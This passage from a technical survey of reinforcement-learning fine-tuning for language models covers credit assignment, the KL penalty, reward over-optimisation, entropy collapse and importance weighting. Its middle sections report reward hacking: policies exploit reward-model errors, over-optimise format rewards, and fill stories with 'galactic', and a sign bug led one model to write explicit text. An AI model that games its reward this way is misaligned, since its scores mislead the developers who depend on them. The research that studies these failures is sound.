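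$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the share of the credit that depends on relevance, and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The weights average one, so each reward keeps its total influence on the response. The method uses the policy's existing ability, from before reinforcement learning, to make different predictions when given the answer. It requires about one extra forward pass per reward and no extra generation.

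Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, a version of GRPO that normalises each reward separately but gives all tokens equal credit. MRTPO raised average accuracy on database queries from 67.3% to 68.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. On prompts with many constraints, the average gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points. MRTPO did worse than GDPO on one of the six query tests with the smaller model, and 1.8 points worse on one instruction test. All these rewards were verifiable. An assistant that has to be both helpful and harmless presents a similar problem, but matters of taste have no correct answer to give the policy.

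### How much credit an action gets, and where it goes

An agent that uses tools or browses websites takes many actions before it gets a reward, and each action consists of many tokens. The training algorithm has to assign credit to each action and then distribute it over the action's tokens.

Sampling from intermediate points is harder here because restoring the text doesn't restore the environment. Zhang's examples are a web page that has changed since the last visit and an API call that may fail on the second attempt. Some methods instead train a critic for whole turns. Others ask a language model to predict how the task would have gone without a particular turn, though Zhang warns that such a prediction is not a measurement.

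Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, worked with simulated environments that can be restored. Their method, FACTOR, returns to two points in each attempt, samples four short continuations from each, and trains a small critic on the results. The credit for action $t$ is the change in the critic's prediction plus any immediate reward:

$$A_t = r_t + V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

FACTOR sets the first value to the group's baseline and the last to zero. The credits then add up exactly to the advantage of the whole attempt, even if the critic's values in between are wrong.

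FACTOR spreads an action's credit over its tokens by giving a copy of the policy the outcome of the action and measuring how much this changes each token's probability. In a successful action, tokens that become more likely get a larger share. The weights always average one, so they don't change the action's total credit. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) also compares each token's probability with and without extra information, in this case a set of grading criteria, but adds the difference directly to the advantage. A large enough difference can therefore penalise a token in a successful attempt or reward one in a failed attempt.

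Summing the loss over tokens can distort how credit is divided between actions. If two actions are each assigned a credit of 0.5, but one has 6 tokens and the other has 60, their total weights become 3 and 30. FACTOR avoids this by averaging over the tokens within each action before combining the actions.

Ma and colleagues tested FACTOR on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), all simulated in text, with a reward for success. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate, in percentage points, when they removed each part of FACTOR.

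| Removed from FACTOR | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credit for each action | −2.1 | −1.9 | −3.5 |
| Unequal credit for tokens within an action | +0.2 | −1.6 | −2.1 |

The amount of credit each action received mattered more than how that credit was divided among the action's tokens. Dividing it evenly did not hurt performance on ALFWorld, and it hurt most on ScienceWorld, where the tasks take the most steps.

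FACTOR beat SERL, the strongest method that the researchers reran, by 2.2 to 4.2 points, but took 1.25 times as long to train and used 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment. When the researchers gave SERL the same number of GPU-hours as FACTOR, SERL was 1.6 points behind on ALFWorld and 1.8 on WebShop. That comparison didn't equalise the number of interactions, which add little expense in a text simulation but could be the main expense for an agent using real websites or laboratory equipment.

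## The KL penalty and the distance from the starting model

Finer-grained credit assignment helps a policy raise its reward faster, but a model with a higher reward isn't always better. A language model begins reinforcement learning with grammar, coherence and variety it learned from text. Few rewards measure those qualities directly, so training on reward alone can raise the score while making them worse.

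### What training on reward alone can lose

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books, with a reward from a classifier trained to recognise favourable Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and repeated those words in two separate continuations of one passage. Researchers call this loss of fluency language drift. Training with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, also produced gibberish, since garbled text can be as varied as fluent text.

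Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the average reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. A better classifier would therefore not remove the whole problem, because even a perfect reward would favour a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

### The exact solution

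The KL penalty changes which policy is best, and we can write that policy down exactly. For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The best policy is the reweighted starting model from the coverage calculations:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

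To prove this, we take logarithms and rearrange to get $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy.

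Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training then looks for the closest approximation to the posterior that the network can represent. The ratio between two responses shows how the update works:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}$$

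Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$ is the odds that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of $y$ over $y'$ by the labeller's odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the labeller's odds, as if ten independent labellers had made the same choice. Using a small $\beta$ therefore means trusting the reward model heavily. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$.

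Training may stop well short of $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below the best possible at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### How much a response can gain

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z$ lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$, so, as in the coverage calculations, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. When $R/\beta = 10$, that factor is about 22,000, and a response with a starting probability of one in a million can reach at most about 2.2%. More samples or better credit assignment can't raise this limit, because it applies to the optimum of the objective. To reach a probability of one half, the response needs $R/\beta$ to be about 13.8, the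 natural logarithm of a million.

The same limit also applies to any group of responses, so it protects fluency. If the starting model writes gibberish once in a billion responses, the optimal policy writes it at most once in about 45,000, even if the reward model gives gibberish the highest possible reward. The limit is tighter per token when responses are long. If a policy raised each token's probability by 1% of its value, the probability of the whole response would reach the limit of 22,000 times its starting value after about 1,000 tokens.

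The KL penalty helps keep a model's text fluent, but fluent text can still be what human raters least want, as a programming error at OpenAI showed. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a code change. They say this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the model towards low scores while keeping it close to natural language. The labelling instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. In terms of the exact solution, the target had become $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which favours fluent text with low scores.

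Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences from the starting model. In some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, such as 10 nats when training for positive sentiment.

### Reward over-optimisation

A policy can also exploit errors in the reward model while its text stays readable. Measuring this against human judgement is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and set the KL penalty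 to zero in most PPO runs.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

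The square root follows from the exact solution if we assume that the scores of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. Multiplying that distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizing raises its mean by $s^2/\beta$ without changing its width, at a KL divergence of $s^2/2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a gain of $s\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. A gain of two standard deviations therefore requires a divergence of two nats, and a gain of four requires eight.

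Larger proxy reward models, and more comparisons to train them on, gave better gold scores, but a larger policy didn't over-optimise more. A 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, yet both reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence from their starting models.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty helps. Policies at the same distance from the starting model had about the same gold score with or without the penalty, so its effect was similar to stopping training earlier. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. These findings also depend on treating the gold reward model as the truth against which the proxy is judged.

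More recent work has asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the true gain in a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards:

$$\text{gain} \le s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and may lower the true reward. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds at most 2.3 nats to the usable distance. An increase from 8 to 10.3 nats would raise the maximum gain by 13%.

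Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. They optimised by keeping the best of $N$ responses or by reweighting the policy's distribution, so the fit doesn't show that PPO or GRPO would follow the same curve.

### When the penalty fails

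Independent noise in the proxy would slow the rise of the gold score but wouldn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy. For the gold score to fall, the reward model must make other kinds of errors, such as misjudging rare responses by an enormous amount.

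*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a KL penalty may give no protection against such errors. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose an error of at least $x$ points has a probability of $x^{-3}$ under the starting model, which is a heavy tail. A policy could move 1% of its probability onto responses overrated by 10,000 points and raise its average score by 100 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.2 nats. If errors were normally distributed, moving 1% of the probability onto errors of ten standard deviations would raise the average score by 0.1 of a standard deviation, with a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats.

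With a heavy tail, a policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high score while its responses are no better on average than the starting model's. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the paper proves that the penalised optimum does improve true quality. The infinite case is an idealisation, because real models have limited response lengths and so finitely many possible responses, but a few hugely overrated responses could cause the same problem.

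Methods that train no separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, whose training formula contains the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the win rates followed Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, which fit the data with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length, which a policy often exploits, did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

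Current models have the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps against reward models for creative writing and clinical counselling. Scores from both reward models rose steadily, while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

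All of this text was fluent, including the stories about a galactic empire, and the fault becomes visible only across many stories. The training loss included a KL regulariser, but such terms sometimes measure the distance from a recent policy instead of the starting model. A term of that kind limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the starting model, so these runs are not a clean test of the standard penalty.

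### The cost to rare tokens

The penalty can also hold back changes that developers want. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, and every correct answer depends on three choices that the starting model makes with a probability of 2% each. The starting model succeeds 8 times in a million, and the optimal policy under the penalty succeeds only about 15% of the time. If a correct answer requires ten such choices, the optimal policy almost never succeeds.

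Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, observed this effect in a small model. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to $N$ digits, writing out each step. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on slightly longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for the right sum. Success depended on a few "critical tokens" at the steps that handle the extra digits, where the model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. A mistake at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer. The model's predictions were also less certain at these tokens than in the rest of its text.

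Despite the paper's title, the proposed method keeps the penalty and weakens it where the starting model is uncertain. It multiplies each token's penalty by

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

Here $H$ is the starting model's entropy at that position, $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight falls as entropy rises. A token has a weight of 1 when the starting model is certain of it. For the model trained on up to seven digits, certainty at the critical tokens was 0.13 lower than elsewhere. If the certainty elsewhere was close to 1, $k = 10$ would cut the penalty at a critical token to about a quarter.

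This model then learned eight-digit sums substantially better with the weighted penalty. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to where it started. The method can't help where the starting model is confidently wrong, because the penalty keeps its full weight there. That may matter more for stronger models, since the gap in certainty shrank from 0.33 in the model trained on three digits to 0.13 in the one trained on seven. The evidence is limited to one tiny model and one arithmetic task.

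### Dropping the penalty, and what replaces it

Researchers who train on verifiable rewards often remove the KL penalty, as DAPO does. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument. A reward model is trained to judge text from a particular policy, so its scores become less reliable as the trained policy moves away from that one. A check on a final answer works equally well at any distance, so the penalty may be unnecessary and may restrict learning. Some papers remove the penalty for simplicity, including *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), which sets the coefficient to zero and cites recent work that did the same.

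The penalty may make little difference to accuracy. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from GRPO raised average accuracy over five tests from 53.4% to 54.0% and made responses 2% longer. With a different reward that also scored something besides correctness, removing the penalty slightly lowered accuracy.

The argument about reliable checks covers only exploitation of a reward model. An answer checker doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable or whether the model can still do other things. Many training runs also add a reward for format, which is easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. In experiments on grade-school mathematics, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a policy trained without regularisation optimised the format reward too heavily, at the expense of accuracy.

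That paper also proposes replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients and so favours policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. It compares this method with the KL penalty alone and with the KL penalty plus reference resets, which periodically replace the frozen reference model with the current policy. In RLHF, gradient regularisation without a KL penalty did best in most cases, and its advantage was largest with weak reward models. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

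Baldo and colleagues instead penalise specific unwanted behaviours as they appear. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for behaviour that the reward model seems to wrongly reward. It can then add one item to a list of penalties. A second model checks every response against the list and deducts half a point for each match. The method drops a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

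| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best → final | With evolving penalties, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

The added penalties slowed the decline and also raised the peak, which stopping early could not have done. They didn't remove the decline completely, and they can target only habits that the language model detects.

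### Staying close without a penalty

Training on a policy's own samples may keep it near the starting model even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on unrelated tests, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Across dozens of training settings, GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss on these tests. SFT lost more of the old abilities to reach similar accuracy on the new task.

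Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting under either method. Their best evidence comes from a small image network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. Further training taught it to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Lambert quotes the 0.96 from this toy task, but the figure for the language models was 0.71.

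They also tested why GRPO stays closer to the starting model. On the chemistry questions, a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct samples behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that used both correct and incorrect examples behaved like SFT. Sampling from the current policy therefore seems to matter more than learning from failures. In the toy task, however, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model's own predictions.

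The exact solution suggests why. With a right-or-wrong reward, as $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the starting model restricted to its correct responses. Among policies that always succeed, this one is closest to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches the closest successful policy under certain conditions. They model training as repeatedly keeping the correct samples and fitting the policy to them as well as possible.

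Ordinary gradient steps don't quite reach the successful policy closest to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives one correct response a probability of 40%, another correct response 10%, and wrong responses 50%. The closest successful policy would keep the four-to-one ratio between the correct responses, giving them 80% and 20%. But if each of the three options has its own parameter and training follows the exact gradient, the first response already makes up about 96% of the correct ones by the time the success rate reaches 98%. The policy moves further than it needs to because the gradient favors the correct response that was already more likely.

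*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that GRPO forgets less than SFT and stays closer to the starting model, but it finds a weaker link between distance and forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, a larger KL divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The correlation between them was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation.

These results also depend on the kind of reward. Once a policy answers nearly every question correctly, a right-or-wrong reward barely changes it further, whereas a reward model can nearly always give some response a higher score. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, although PPO was also learning from its own samples. The same kind of training produced Ziegler and colleagues' gibberish. So the argument for dropping the penalty with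 verifiable rewards doesn't apply to preference rewards.

### Changes in the weights

If a policy's behavior has changed little, most of its weights might also be unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning updates only a small part of a language model's parameters, whereas SFT changes nearly all of them. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same sparse updates but traced them to rounding.

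Their models stored weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart. If an update changes a weight of that size by 0.000001, the result rounds back to the old value and the weight appears unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared, showing that small updates were spread throughout the network.

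The size of the weight changes also predicted forgetting poorly. In the toy task, the total change in the weights explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and the best of the three weight-based measures explained 58%, compared with 96% for KL divergence.

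## Why training becomes unstable: lost entropy, stale samples and rounding errors

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, so removing the penalty also removes the only term in the objective that rewards variety. Ahmadian and colleagues expected a strong starting model to keep training stable, but their models' responses were short and their runs kept the penalty. Two problems are common in longer runs without it: the policy can stop producing varied responses, or it can train on responses that no longer match its own probabilities. The experiments described here on both problems used verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics and code.

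### How a policy runs out of variety

Training makes successful responses more likely, so later batches contain more responses like them. *DAPO* (2025) found that some groups of samples in early GRPO runs were nearly identical. Similar responses tend to earn the same reward, and when rewards don't vary, even the exact gradient vanishes. The policy then stops learning from that prompt, whether it has settled on a right or wrong answer.

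Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the loss of entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so little changed in the last two thirds of training.

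Accuracy $R$ and average token entropy $H$ followed a simple curve in these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of choices per token, accuracy rises linearly under the formula as that number falls. The number has little room to fall, because its minimum is one and the model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had an entropy of 0.37 nats before training, or about 1.4 choices per token.

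At zero entropy, the formula gives a ceiling of $b - a$, which one can estimate early in a run. Suppose accuracy is 20% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 38% at 0.3. Fitting the formula to those two points gives a ceiling of about 51%.

A good fit doesn't show that the lack of entropy causes the plateau. Both curves move quickly and then flatten, so a formula with two free constants could fit them even if accuracy stopped rising because the policy had learned what it could from the training problems. To test whether entropy is the cause, researchers have to change it and see whether accuracy changes too, which requires knowing which updates reduce entropy.

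### Which updates lower entropy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start with the smallest possible update, a small increase $\varepsilon$ in the logit of one token with probability $p_k$. The token gains probability $\varepsilon p_k(1-p_k)$, which the other tokens lose in proportion to their own probabilities, and the entropy changes by

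$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, p_k\,(H + \log p_k)$$

This is negative when $p_k$ is greater than $e^{-H}$, or one divided by the effective number of choices. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 0.80 nats and the threshold is 45%. Raising the probability of the 70% token therefore lowers entropy, while raising that of either other token increases it. Penalties have the opposite effect, so penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy.

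A policy-gradient step changes all the logits at once. Cui and colleagues give the expected result for a learning rate $\eta$ and token advantages $A$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\; \pi(v)A(v)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages. The next table applies the formula to the three tokens, assuming one earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

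| Rewarded token | Expected change in entropy |
|---|---|
| The 70% token | $-0.099\,\eta$ |
| The 20% token | $+0.066\,\eta$ |
| The 10% token | $+0.032\,\eta$ |

These changes add up to zero, so a policy whose probabilities were unrelated to success would not generally lose entropy from such updates. But if each token is right as often as its probability suggests, the average change is $-0.05\,\eta$. Good pretraining tends to make likely tokens better than unlikely ones, and reinforcement learning then sharpens the distribution around the likely ones. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues conclude in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that even strictly on-policy training will lose entropy if the starting model's confidence already matches the reward.

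The formula predicts real training quite well. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared successive checkpoints of Qwen2.5 models trained with six algorithms. When they excluded failed runs, the covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 95.5% of cases.

Sampling noise may also lower entropy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with the same reward. On average its parameters don't move, but each batch moves them in a random direction. If a policy gives two responses equal probability, a step to 60–40 in either direction lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. The paper reports that expected entropy fell as predicted even when every sample received a reward of −1.

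This result requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along each update, which it isn't always. For a choice between two tokens controlled by one logit, entropy stops being concave once the more likely token's probability exceeds about 82%. Small random changes to the logit then raise entropy on average. Much of a pretrained model's text consists of tokens to which the model gives a higher probability than that, so noise alone probably can't explain the whole collapse.

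### Clipping and rare tokens

PPO's clipping adds to the problem because its upper limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones, as Shao and colleagues argued in their work on random rewards. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with 90% probability has an upper limit of 108%, so the limit has no effect. In *DAPO*'s experiments, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 20%.

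The remedy in that paper, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. If a 1% token rose exactly to the limit in every batch, it would reach 50% after about 16 batches instead of 22. Adding Clip-Higher to a GRPO run on the Qwen2.5 32-billion-parameter base model slowed the loss of entropy and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%, a small part of the rise from 30% to 50% produced by all the paper's changes together. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also finds that a higher upper limit can slow the loss of entropy in models trained further after pretraining.

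The lower limit raises entropy, whereas the upper limit reduces it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) found this by removing each limit separately in mathematics training. A lower limit stops repeated penalties from pushing an unlikely token's probability towards zero within one batch. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses both effects to control entropy during training, with wider limits for rare tokens than for common ones. Applying this to the upper limit made entropy rise steadily, and applying it to the lower limit made entropy fall. One of the paper's schedules raises entropy early, when exploration is most useful, and reduces it later.

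Cui and colleagues limit updates from tokens with high covariance in two ways. Clip-Cov ignores the gradients of a few such tokens chosen at random, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports results for both. The table gives plain averages of the seven mathematics scores on that page, and these averages differ from the published ones by up to 1.3 points.

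| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% | 21.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8% | 46.5% | 35.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% | 32.3% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% | 36.8% |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still over ten times higher. This is better evidence that lost entropy limits performance than the fitted curve is, because the methods changed entropy directly. But they also changed which tokens the policy learned from, which could itself improve accuracy. The gains weren't uniform either, since Clip-Higher lowered the larger model's MATH-500 score from 84.2% to 77.2%.

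These methods don't guarantee stability either. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response then failed, so most updates contained no differences in reward that the policy could use to recover.

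### Longer fine-tuning, worse reinforcement learning

A policy can also lose much of its entropy before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each version for 400 steps with GRPO, using DAPO's upper clip limit, no KL penalty and a reward for passing all the unit tests. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

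| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 in a larger test, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% → 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% → 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% → 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% → 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% → 55.3% |

Longer fine-tuning generally gave a better score before reinforcement learning and a worse one during it. A developer who chose the version with the highest pass@1 would have chosen the worst one for further training. But in the last column, which uses 128 samples per problem instead of 20, the difference after training between the shortest and longest fine-tuning is only 4.4 points instead of 32.5, and every version got worse. Each test used only 40 problems.

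Aphale and Liu attribute the result to the loss of reward differences within groups. With groups of eight, at least half of all groups have identical rewards once the success rate falls to 8.3%. In one run, the longest-trained version's success rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200, where 85% of groups would contain no success. The loss of reward differences explains why the policy had trouble recovering, but not why its success rate began to fall. Low entropy isn't enough to explain the decline, because a policy that always gives the same answer can always be right. Neither a KL penalty nor a form of fine-tuning that discourages overconfidence rescued this version.

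By contrast, all versions of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved slightly during reinforcement learning. They started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%, well above the level at which identical rewards become common. Longer fine-tuning therefore seems most dangerous for a model that still fails most of its attempts. A short stage of SFT can still help. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, it got a weak model to attempt the task.

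### When falling entropy is harmless

A policy that learns to avoid mistakes has to become less random. Suppose it chooses equally among eight responses, of which two are correct and use different methods. If training leaves only two equally likely responses, entropy falls from 2.08 to 0.69 nats, whether both are correct or only one is. In the second case, the policy has lost a good method and still fails half the time.

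Yu and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the entropy of whole responses according to whether they succeed:

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{success}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{failure})$$

Here $p$ is the success rate and $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about whether a response will succeed. They also group the successful responses by method, since losing a method matters more than losing different wordings of the same one.

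In their experiments, GTPO, another GRPO variant, drove token entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models it trained still reached 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH-500. The best 7-billion-parameter model, trained with DAPO, reached 77.2%. More entropy didn't consistently mean higher accuracy. For every trained model, failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones, so some of the lost entropy probably came from errors. But wherever the researchers could measure it, training also reduced the variety of correct methods. They ran each algorithm with only one random seed at each model size, so small differences between algorithms may be due to chance.

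It also matters when a run loses entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that a run's accuracy correlated more closely with its entropy over the whole of training than with its final entropy. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about the same. Losing entropy at the end does little harm to accuracy because the policy has little exploration left to do, whereas losing it early affects every later batch.

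### Small errors over many tokens

Even a policy with plenty of entropy can train badly on responses that a different policy wrote. The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy $\pi$. If the samples came from another policy $\mu$, each response needs a correction factor, or importance weight:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

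The logarithm of the product is a sum, so differences between the two policies add up over the response. If the log-probabilities differ at each token by an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% of the token's probability, the sum over $T$ tokens has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{T}$.

| Response length in tokens | Standard deviation of $\log w$ | Typical factor | Effective share of samples |
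|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 24 | 0.005% |

At 10,000 tokens, the correction factor typically varies by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) in either direction. The last column shows how many equally weighted samples would be as informative as the weighted ones, assuming normally distributed errors. At 100,000 tokens, a few responses with very large weights would dominate almost any batch.

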